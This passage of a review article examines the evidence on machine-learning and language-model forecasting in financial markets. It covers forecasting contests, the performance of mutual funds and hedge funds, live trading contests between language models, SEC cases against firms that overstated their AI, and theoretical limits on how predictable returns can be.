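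The forecast score penalises probability placed far from the fifth where the asset ends up. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the benchmark, which gives every fifth a 20% chance, scores 0.16. A team that put a 100% chance on a randomly chosen fifth would average 0.32, twice the benchmark's score. The portfolio benchmark held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 (23.3%) beat the forecast benchmark and 47 (28.8%) beat the portfolio benchmark. Eleven (6.7%) beat both, which is the number to expect if the two abilities were unrelated, since 23.3% of 28.8% is 6.7%. Across the teams with original forecasts, the correlation between forecast accuracy and risk-adjusted return was 0.04.

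One likely reason is that a team could beat the forecast benchmark without knowing which way prices would move. A fund of short-term bonds barely changes in price, so it often ranks near the middle, while a volatile stock tends to rank at the top or bottom. Volatility is fairly easy to forecast, but an investor can't tell from it what to buy. The gains were also small. The 11 teams that beat both benchmarks improved on the forecast benchmark by at most 2.2%.

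The portfolio scores look larger in size than they would on the usual annual scale. Makridakis and colleagues call them annualised, but the published figures match the total return divided by the daily standard deviation. Dividing them by about 15.5, the square root of the number of trading days, gives ordinary annual Sharpe ratios. The benchmark's is 0.03, and the teams average −0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.63. Makridakis and colleagues treat a score above 6.4, which 16 teams reached, as a notable improvement. That threshold corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of about 0.41, which is less than half a standard error from zero after one year.

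M6 was an imperfect test of the best methods because many entrants lost interest. Only 26 of the 163 teams made a new submission in every round, and 39 never updated their first one. M6 was also open to any method, so its averages are weak evidence about neural networks in particular.

The overall winner, Filip Staněk, used a system in which one neural network sets the parameters of another model. He came fourth in forecasting and sixth in investment. He has said that he made his portfolio more or less similar to other teams' portfolios, depending on his current rank, to improve his chance of a prize. This was a sensible way to compete, but it makes his return a poor measure of his forecasts.

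Other contests collect finished models and score them later. The trading firm Jane Street closed one to new entries in February 2021 and scored the models on the following six months of market data. The winner, Yirun Zhang, used a feedforward network combined with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs. Scoring the models on later data rules out tuning to the test data, but it doesn't rule out luck, and more than 4,000 teams took part. If 4,000 entrants had no skill and made independent bets, the luckiest would be expected to have an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 5 over six months. Many entries were surely similar, which lowers that figure, but first place alone is still weak evidence of skill.

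### Mutual funds that hold what a network would buy

Funds have much longer records than contests, but they rarely disclose how they choose stocks. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, revised in January 2026, inferred it from their holdings. They trained a three-layer network like that of Gu and colleagues, adding measures drawn from company filings, earnings calls and news. Each quarter they scored every stock from −5 to +5 according to the network's forecast, then computed for each fund:

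alignment = sum of (weight in the fund − weight in its benchmark index) × stock's score

If a fund holds 3% of its money in a stock with a score of 5 and the index holds 1%, the fund gains (0.03 − 0.01) × 5 = 0.1 from that position. The sample covers 5,024 US stock funds from 2002 to 2022.

The top tenth of funds by alignment beat the bottom tenth by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjustment for risk. About half of that gap came from the bottom tenth's poor results. The top tenth's alpha was 1.1% to 1.4% a year before fees, and the average fund in the sample charged about 1.2%. Funds in the top tenth charged less than others, so their investors may have kept a little of that alpha.

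A long-short portfolio based directly on the network's forecasts had an alpha of 27.8% a year in the backtest. Mutual funds should not be expected to match that, because they mostly cannot sell short and have to stay near an index of fairly large companies. Even so, the gap between 28% in the backtest and 1% in live markets is large.

Many of these funds may also not have used machine learning at all. A manager who buys cheap, profitable companies after reading their accounts could score highly without using a model. Funds in the top group replaced only 57.5% of their portfolios a year, less than those in the bottom group, whereas the stocks a network ranks highest change much faster. Hu and colleagues interpret the low turnover as skill in controlling costs, but a simpler explanation is that many of the managers were not following a network. Hindsight may also contribute, since researchers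 published many of the network's predictors only during or after the period.

Hu and colleagues have some evidence for their interpretation. The 46 funds they found that described themselves as using AI scored about one standard deviation higher than other funds of the same style. Fund companies with more AI specialists also scored higher. But when they put the alignment of a fund's holdings and the company's share of AI specialists into one regression, only the alignment predicted performance, which fits the view that a fund's holdings matter more than how it chose them.

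Funds marketed as using AI have a modest record. In 2022 Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren found that a small group of AI-powered mutual funds did better than comparable funds run by people, but no better than the market. One of the best-known AI funds, the exchange-traded fund AIEQ, launched in October 2017 using IBM's Watson system and trailed the S&P 500 by a wide margin over its first seven years.

### Hedge funds and trading firms

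Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund, is the closest thing to a public test of crowdsourced machine learning. It gives outsiders disguised market data, lets them stake a cryptocurrency on their models' predictions, and trades on a combination of those predictions. Its flagship fund reportedly lost about 17% in 2023 and gained about 25% in 2024. The fund looks excellent if measured from the start of 2024, but someone who invested a year earlier would have gained about 4% over two years, when Treasury bills returned about 10%.

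Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports that Numerai's assets grew from about $540 million to more than $900 million in the year to December 2026. Growth of that size usually comes mostly from new deposits, so it reflects investor demand rather than returns.

Large trading firms say they use machine learning but seldom disclose how much it earns them. Bloomberg reported in 2017 that AI had contributed about half the profits of one large Man Group fund by 2015, while controlling only a small share of the fund's assets. XTX Markets describes machine learning as the basis of its price forecasts for tens of thousands of instruments. According to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*, new machine-learning PhDs can earn $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year at such firms, and Qube Research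 & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Firms would be unlikely to keep paying this much if machine learning were useless to them. But a trading firm's profit also depends on its speed, its costs and its access to markets, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the profit comes from the forecasts.

The Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies is the usual example given to prove that markets can be beaten. It returned an average of about 66% a year before fees and 39% after them from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm. Luck cannot plausibly explain three decades of such returns, so the markets it traded had exploitable structure. Renaissance keeps its methods secret, so it is not publicly known whether neural networks found that structure, and the record began long before deep learning became practical. The fund is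 closed to outsiders and limited in size. In 2020, when Medallion gained about 76%, a Renaissance stock fund that outsiders could buy lost around a fifth of its value.

Even established quantitative funds can lose money together. Goldman Sachs estimated that quantitative funds that trade stocks lost about 4% in June and July 2025 through a steady run of small losses. MSCI's *Transparency and Insights into Nonlinear Factor Effects Through Market Regimes* (2026) attributes the losses to unusual combinations of factors (characteristics such as momentum that many stocks share), and an earlier MSCI analysis also cited crowded trades. If many funds hold the same positions and some cut back, the stocks they own fall and those they have shorted rise. The remaining funds then lose money, even if their forecasts would have been right in calmer conditions.

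MSCI, which sells a machine-learning model, suggests that the technique can help because it captures effects that linear models miss. In its simulation, the neural-network factor had an information ratio of 2.3 over about 25 years but 1.4 over the last five. The recent figure is still high, but a simulation can't show how the factor would have done once many funds were trading on it. If funds all train similar networks on similar data, crowding could get worse.

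### Language models trading in real time

Since late 2025 several groups have had language models trade in real time, so the test period cannot be in the models' training data. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the research firm Nof1. In October 2025 it gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for 17 days, with borrowing that could multiply gains and losses up to 20 times.

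Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek about 5%. The four American models all lost heavily. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%, while the final balance in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* implies a loss of 59%.

Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated traders who bought and sold the same assets as the models at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. Midway through the contest, when the best models had more than doubled their money, about 10% of the random traders had done as well. Among six independent random traders, at least one would do that well 47% of the time. By the end, the models' results looked typical of random trading. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from 17 days of returns has a standard error of about 4.6, so the contest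 was too short to detect any plausible level of skill.

Nof1 held another round from late November, using tokens that track US technology stocks. Eight models traded under four sets of rules. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of both rounds, reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% under one set of rules but 12.1% across all four. The review also cites a tally of 11 similar contests, where the median model made money in only two.

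The rankings change from one contest to the next. DeepSeek's models are a good example:

- In Alpha Arena's first round, DeepSeek came second of six.
- In a seven-week test on US stocks with simulated money, by Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, it came first with 14.2%. An S&P 500 fund gained 4.3% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%.
- In a six-week live test described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, it came last with a loss of 15.1%, while Qwen gained almost 10%.

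The versions and markets differed, but luck alone could explain most of this. In the historical tests in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Jiang and colleagues attribute GPT-5's poor result to its tendency to repeat the market consensus, but seven weeks of trading is too little evidence for such a specific explanation.

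*When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes that language models can trade profitably in real time, often beating a buy-and-hold strategy. In the same experiment, however, one trading program's return on Tesla shares ranged from −38.7% to +21.9% depending on which language model it used. A model's general ability doesn't seem to predict how well it trades. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day test, models that people rated highly as chatbots did not necessarily trade better.

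*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence because it followed many more accounts, 3,505 in all, which users had funded with real cryptocurrency. All ran the same Qwen model and traded twelve highly speculative tokens for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. Conditions were harsh, since each trade incurred a 2.3% fee and the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest token. Fees alone would halve an account that bought and sold with its full balance about 15 times.

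Their second group, from June to August 2026, paid much lower fees. Most of its several hundred agents traded cryptocurrency futures with pretend money at live prices. Together they lost $217,000 by late July, and would still have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees were not the main cause. In one four-day comparison, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human retail traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders. But the simulation favoured the agents, because it left out slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price obtained) and some financing costs.

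Barton and colleagues found that the agents typically used fivefold leverage whether the market was calm or volatile. Automatically selling each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 39 basis points. The agents would still have lost money, but this improvement shows that part of the loss came from poor risk control rather than poor forecasts.

### What sellers have claimed

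In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first cases against investment advisers for overstating their use of AI. Delphia had told clients from 2019 to 2023 that it used machine learning on their spending and social-media data to choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", a claim it could not substantiate. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

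In a later case, Rimar Capital and two of its executives raised almost $4 million with the help of claims about an AI trading platform. In October 2024 they agreed to pay $310,000 in penalties over those claims. In February 2025 the SEC set up a unit whose tasks include combating fraud involving AI. That December the SEC accused several supposed trading platforms and investment clubs of taking at least $14 million from people they had attracted with supposedly AI-generated tips.

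These cases were about whether the technology existed, not whether it made money. To check that it exists, a buyer can ask for dated forecasts that a third party can verify, and for trading records that show the firm acted on them. To check that it makes money, the buyer needs audited returns after all fees for every account and fund the firm has run, including those it closed. The buyer should also ask when live trading began and when the firm last changed the model, because sellers often join a backtest and a live record into one line on a chart. Even an accurate three-year record with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a *t*-statistic of only 0.87, which is too low to prove skill.

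## How much predictable structure can markets leave?

Live records are too short to show how much predictability remains, so economists have also tried to work out how much could remain in theory. Their answers range from almost none to a fifth of the monthly variation in stock market returns.

Paul Samuelson argued in 1965 that investors trade away any price rise they can foresee, as long as they want no reward for waiting or bearing risk. Only news then moves a share's price, even if the company's profits are highly predictable. An ice-cream maker earns more every summer, but its shares needn't rise every spring. His proof assumes that investors forecast properly and does not show that real investors do.

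In 1970, Eugene Fama described the efficient market hypothesis as the claim that prices "fully reflect" the available information. He also pointed out a difficulty in testing it, now called the joint hypothesis problem. Suppose a network's portfolio earns 8% a year above the riskless rate, and a model of risk implies that 5% is fair compensation for the portfolio's risks. The remaining 3%, called alpha, may mean that the market mispriced the stocks or that the model leaves out a risk investors care about. More data on the same portfolio can't separate these explanations.

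Risk becomes a less plausible explanation as the Sharpe ratio rises. With normally distributed returns, a portfolio with an annual ratio of 2 loses money relative to Treasury bills in about one year in 44. Investors would have to fear those losses intensely to pass up such a return.

### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that perfectly efficient prices are impossible if information costs money. In their model, some traders pay for a signal about an asset's future value, and the others try to infer it from the price. If the price revealed the signal completely, traders who hadn't paid would do just as well as those who had, so nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information and a single trader could profit by buying the signal.

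Noise solves the problem because some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and their trades hide part of the signal. Other traders then keep paying for the signal until the gain from having it just covers its cost.

A fund with $1 billion that spends $10 million a year on data, computers and staff must earn an extra 1% a year to cover that cost. Even if its forecasts are good, its investors may be no better off. The mutual funds whose holdings looked most like a network's choices earned alpha before fees about equal to an average fund's fee, which left their investors with roughly no gain.

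The minimum predictability depends on how much money a fund can invest. The same $10 million is only 0.01% of $100 billion, so the minimum could be tiny for large companies, whose shares investors can trade in huge amounts. It should be larger for small companies, where a fund can invest only a little, and these companies have also been the source of most of the profits from neural network forecasts.

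### What happens after publication

A predictable return can be compensation for risk, mispricing that is too costly to trade away, or structure that nobody has yet learned. Once a researcher publishes the pattern, compensation for risk should mostly survive because the risk is still there. Mispricing should shrink, but more slowly where trading is expensive.

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested this in 2016 with 97 published predictors of US stock returns. On average, long-short returns were 26% lower between the end of the original study's data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A return of 1% a month in the original study would fall to 0.74% and then to 0.42%.

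Few investors could have read about the predictor before its publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall as an upper limit on how much of the original return came from luck in the search. They attribute the further fall after publication to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. Returns fell less in stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, as the mispricing explanation implies.

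A 2020 study of 39 stock markets by Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller found a reliable decline in the returns on published trading strategies after publication only in the United States. Higher trading costs may have kept investors from using the strategies in other countries. Another possibility is that the US returns fell partly because trading there became much cheaper around the same time, regardless of publication.

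Andrew Lo's 2004 adaptive markets hypothesis holds that market efficiency is a matter of degree. Traders learn by trial and error, successful strategies attract imitators until the profits shrink, and opportunities return when traders leave or conditions change. This fits the decline in returns after publication and the weaker results of machine-learning portfolios since about 2002. However, the hypothesis allows predictability to rise or fall, so almost any history fits it unless someone states in advance when and where profits should appear.

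### Mispricing that nobody can estimate

Mispricing could also last because investors can't tell which assets are mispriced. *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage* (Da, Nagel and Xiu, 2024) compares an investor who knows every stock's true alpha with one who has to estimate the alphas from past returns.

Da, Nagel and Xiu (2023), the slides for a talk on the same study, give a formula for a simple case. There are N stocks with T months of past returns, and the chance movements of different stocks are independent. S* is the Sharpe ratio of an investor who knows the alphas. The other investor takes positions in proportion to each stock's estimated alpha, and her Sharpe ratio is S:

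(S*)² / S² = 1 + 1/T + N / (T × (S*)²)

The last term comes from estimation errors. Every error gives her a position she shouldn't have, which adds risk. The errors don't change her average return, because she is as likely to overestimate an alpha as to underestimate it.

With 3,000 stocks, 120 months and an ideal ratio of 1 a month (about 3.5 a year):

(S*)² / S² = 1 + 0.008 + 3,000 / 120 = 26.0

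S = 1 / √26.0 = 0.196 a month, or about 0.7 a year

Four-fifths of the ideal Sharpe ratio is unattainable, even before trading costs. If the mispricing is spread evenly and each stock has a monthly volatility of 10%, the typical alpha is 0.18% a month. With ten years of data, the standard error of its estimate is 0.91%. One such alpha would need about 12,000 months of data, or a thousand years, to be two standard errors from zero.

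Weak mispricing is even harder to exploit. Halving the ideal ratio to 0.5 a month cuts the achievable ratio by about three-quarters, to 0.17 a year. Competition may therefore stop well before it removes all mispricing, because what remains is too small for anyone to find reliably.

If a few stocks have large alphas and the rest have none, cutting the small estimates more heavily than the large ones works better than taking proportional positions. Da and colleagues derive a method that shrinks each estimate according to how it compares with the spread of all the others. Under their assumptions, no strategy based on past returns can do better when the numbers of stocks and months are large.

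They tested several strategies on US stocks from 1965 to 2020. First they removed the part of each month's returns related to 16 company characteristics and 11 industry sectors. Then they estimated each stock's alpha from the previous 60 months. They repeated this with about 1,300 portfolios of stocks sorted by characteristics or industry, first using all of them and then adding each characteristic only in the year after its publication. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios before costs.

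| Strategy | Individual stocks | All portfolios | Published characteristics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shrinkage method | 0.82 | 1.71 | 0.61 |
| Unadjusted estimates | 0.70 | 1.67 | 0.66 |
| Significant estimates only | 0.65 | 1.49 | 0.35 |
| Lasso | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.45 |

Holding only stocks with statistically significant alphas was too cautious, for the same reason that the lasso does badly with many weak predictors. The strategy held no stocks in 284 of 612 months and an average of six in the others.

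Summaries of the study give different figures. Inquire Europe's *IN CASE YOU MISSED IT* (2025), a report on a talk by Xiu, gives an achievable ratio of about 0.7 and an ideal ratio of 4.8. Chicago Booth Review's *Is There a Ceiling for Gains in Machine-Learned Arbitrage?* (2023) gives 0.5 and 3, which come from an earlier version of the study that used ten years of data for each estimate. In the 2024 version, the ideal ratio averages 4.8. The introduction to that version gives achievable ratios below 0.7, but its detailed results give 0.82 for individual stocks.

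The 4.8 is much less certain than the 0.82. True alphas are unobservable, so Da and colleagues add up the squared estimates and subtract what chance alone would produce. With roughly 2,800 stocks and 60 months, chance contributes about 47 to this sum in monthly units, while an annual ratio of 4.8 contributes only 1.9. Measuring each stock's volatility from 60 months of data inflates the sum by a few percent, which could produce a ratio near 5 even if no stock were mispriced.

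As a separate check, the formula implies that the ideal ratio would have to be about 4.1 for unadjusted estimates to yield 0.70 a year with that many stocks and months. This suggests the gap is real, although its exact size is doubtful. About 7.6% of individual stocks also had *t*-statistics beyond ±2, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

The figure of 0.82 is also not a ceiling for neural networks in general. The test on individual stocks treats characteristics such as momentum as sources of risk and removes the returns they predict, but the networks of Gu and colleagues profit from those characteristics. The test also assumes that a stock's alpha hardly changes over five years. The test on portfolios is a closer comparison, and its ratio fell from 1.71 to 0.61 when investors could use only published characteristics. On individual stocks, the profits of every strategy flattened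 after 2005.

### Patterns that only hindsight reveals

Even when investors use all their information well, researchers may later find patterns in returns that nobody could have exploited at the time. Martin and Nagel (2019), in *Market Efficiency in the Age of Big Data*, show this with a model in which investors learn how company characteristics affect future profits.

Suppose that holding many patents raises a company's profit growth by two percentage points, but investors have only noisy data and estimate the effect at five. They pay too much for companies with many patents, and the later returns on those shares are three points too low. A researcher who sees the later data finds that patents predict low returns. An investor at the time couldn't have profited from this, because as far as she knew the estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

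With a handful of characteristics and thousands of companies, such errors are small. When there are nearly as many characteristics as companies, Martin and Nagel find that a standard test on the full history detects predictability almost every time. This happens even though the investors in their model are indifferent to risk and make the best possible use of their data, and no researchers are searching for significant results. When a test uses only earlier data to forecast later returns, it correctly finds no predictability.

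Fama's phrase "fully reflect" is ambiguous in such a market. It could mean that investors know the true effect of every characteristic, or only that they learn about the effects as well as anyone could. Most traditional tests examine the first, stronger claim, and rejecting it shows little except that investors don't know all the true effects.

Martin and Nagel also ran both kinds of test on real US stocks, using each stock's monthly returns over the past ten years and the squares of those returns as predictors. A ridge regression on five decades of data found well-known patterns such as momentum. When they fitted the regression on 20-year windows and tested it on later returns, the predictability was much weaker, and in the latest 15 years there was almost none.

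Real investors are unlikely to learn as well as those in the model, who begin with correct beliefs about how large the effects can be. Learning errors also can't explain profits that persist in later data, such as those from the portfolios that Li and colleagues built from unselected accounting signals. The early profits that Martin and Nagel found may have arisen simply because investors decades ago couldn't process ten years of returns on every stock as easily as a researcher can now.

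### Is a fifth of the market's movement predictable?

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, argue that a poor test result can conceal a lot of predictability. They use the R² that a model achieves to derive a minimum for the R² that someone who knew the true relationship between predictors and returns would achieve.

Their method applies to models whose forecasts are weighted sums of past returns, with weights that depend only on the predictors. These include ridge regression with random features, the technique in the dispute over large index models. The "limits-to-learning gap", L, is the sum of the squared weights in each forecast, averaged over the test months. If every forecast put weights of 0.5 and 0.2 on two past returns, for example, L would be 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

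L measures how much noise the model carries from its training data into its forecasts. If returns were pure noise, a model with a gap of 0.3 should have an R² of about −30%. Suppose it scores −5% instead. The model is still worse than a forecast of zero, but it is much better than a model that learned only noise, so it must have found some signal. The bound is:

true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

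(−0.05 + 0.3) / (1 + 0.3) = 0.19

At least 19% of the variation in returns would then be predictable in principle.

Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 20,000 random features on US data from 1933–1989 and tested them on data from 1990–2024. The estimated minimum predictable share of monthly market returns was 9% with one type of feature and 19% with another, at 95% confidence. None of their models achieved an actual R² above 2%. In a May 2026 update under the same title, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2026) put the two minimums at 6% and 20% and the best R² at 3%. The claim that at least 20% is predictable therefore depends on using the type of feature that gives the higher minimum.

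A true monthly R² of 20% would give an investor who knew the relationship an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.8 by the formula used earlier for timing the S&P 500, or nearer 1.5 over the whole record, against 0.51 for holding the index. Huang and Zhou (2017), in *Upper Bounds on Return Predictability*, describe a limit on R² under rational pricing that the economist Stephen Ross derived from the absence of riskless profits. For monthly market returns, the limit is about 20%. Huang and Zhou add that even the best predictors don't consistently exceed 5%.

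Chen and colleagues can answer that nobody can earn this Sharpe ratio because nobody knows the relationship. Their argument is consistent, but it means we can't test the claim in the most natural way, by seeing whether anyone makes the money, so the case depends almost entirely on the statistics.

The bound assumes that the unpredictable part of returns is independent from month to month, has the same distribution every month and is unrelated to the predictors. This is a weak point because real volatility clusters and tends to rise in crises, when the predictors also move sharply. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average of the past 36 months from each return, divide by the standard deviation over the same months and cap extreme values. The bound held up in their simulations with clustered volatility, but they generated that noise separately from the predictors.

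Small departures from the assumption matter because L is large. Bryzgalova (2026), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, a discussion of the paper, gives typical values of 1 to 3 for L and −80% to −250% for the measured R². Suppose L is 2 and returns are pure noise, but the noise has 10% more variance in the test period than in the training period. The measured R² is then −2 / 1.1, or −182%, and the formula gives:

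(−1.82 + 2) / (1 + 2) = 0.06

The bound would imply at least 6% predictability where there was none. With 30% more variance, it would imply 15%. Less variance in the test period would have the opposite effect, so the error needn't favour the claim, but the confidence interval doesn't account for it in either direction.

Subtracting the past 36-month average also creates some predictability. The average is known in advance, so part of the adjusted return is predictable even if returns are completely random. That part accounts for 1/37, or 2.7%, of the adjusted return's variance. Investors cannot profit from it, but it is about as large as the best R² any of the models achieved.

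Bryzgalova also found that the results depend heavily on choices in the method. The estimated minimum predictability of stock market volatility is 17% with one type of feature and 0% with the other. Capping extreme values affects 25 months of market returns between 1926 and 2024, including October 1987 and several months in 2008. Earlier research found that predictability is concentrated in recessions, so the cap may hide real predictability as well as noise. Chen and colleagues report the highest minimum across many model sizes, which biases it upwards.

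She also notes that the method cannot use boosted trees, transformers or most practical neural networks as its reference model, because their weights on past returns depend on the returns themselves. This limits how the minimum can be calculated, but a valid minimum would still describe the data, whichever model a forecaster used.

The best evidence for the method comes from the other series that Chen and colleagues tried to forecast, such as interest rates and valuation ratios. Series with higher minimums were generally easier to forecast, with a correlation of 0.80 between one set of minimums and the R² of the best nonlinear model. The gap therefore seems to contain some information about predictability. But there were only 14 series, and the fit was poor in places. The Treasury bill rate had a minimum of 10% and a best R² of 10% in the first version, but a minimum of 13% and a best R²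 of 7% in the update. For the difference between long and short interest rates, the minimum was zero, although the models reached 7% or 8%.

The claim of 20% for market returns is therefore possible but weakly supported. That figure isn't needed for the more general point that a negative R² from a badly overfitted model is poor evidence of how predictable returns are.

### What more computing could change

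More computing power doesn't provide more historical data. In the example with 3,000 stocks, doubling the data from 120 to 240 months raises the achievable annual Sharpe ratio from about 0.7 to 0.9, but an investor has to wait ten years for the extra months, and the mispricing has to last that long. Using daily returns doesn't help with lasting mispricing, because it multiplies T by about 21 and divides (S*)² by the same number, so their product in the formula stays the same.

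Complex models may improve especially slowly with more data. Chen and colleagues cite research on large machine-learning models in which the error falls roughly with the tenth root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data, compared with four times under the usual square-root rule. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan, 2025) finds that strategies with many assets and complex rules keep a smaller share of their backtested Sharpe ratio on new data.

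A better model can help by reducing how much there is to learn. Suppose the mispricing of all 3,000 stocks depended on characteristics that 100 portfolios could capture completely. With the same 120 months and the same ideal ratio, the achievable annual Sharpe ratio would rise from 0.7 to 2.6. Economic theory, data from other countries and information that language models extract from company reports could help a forecaster find such a simplification. In practice, the simplification would be incomplete, and choosing it with hindsight would exaggerate the gain, as the fall from 1.71 to 0.61 in the portfolio tests suggests.

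The shortage of history is less of a problem for short-lived patterns. A price pattern that lasts only minutes can repeat thousands of times a year, so a network can learn it from recent data. The main difficulty with these patterns is usually the cost of trading.

Chen and colleagues are more optimistic. Their 2026 update points out that progress in other fields looked flat for years before a breakthrough, as when the error rate in a standard image-recognition test fell from 26.2% to 15.3% in 2012. A similar jump in finance can't be ruled out. But a pattern in returns shrinks as more investors trade on it, whereas test images stay the same when classifiers improve.

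Rivals can buy the same computers. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cheaper information leads more traders to become informed, and prices then reflect more of that information. If better software cut the $1 billion fund's research bill from $10 million to $2 million a year, the fund would need an extra return of only 0.2%, rather than 1%, to break even. Competitors with the same software could keep trading until the extra return fell to little more than 0.2%, and a fund of that size still paying $10 million for the same forecasts would lose money.
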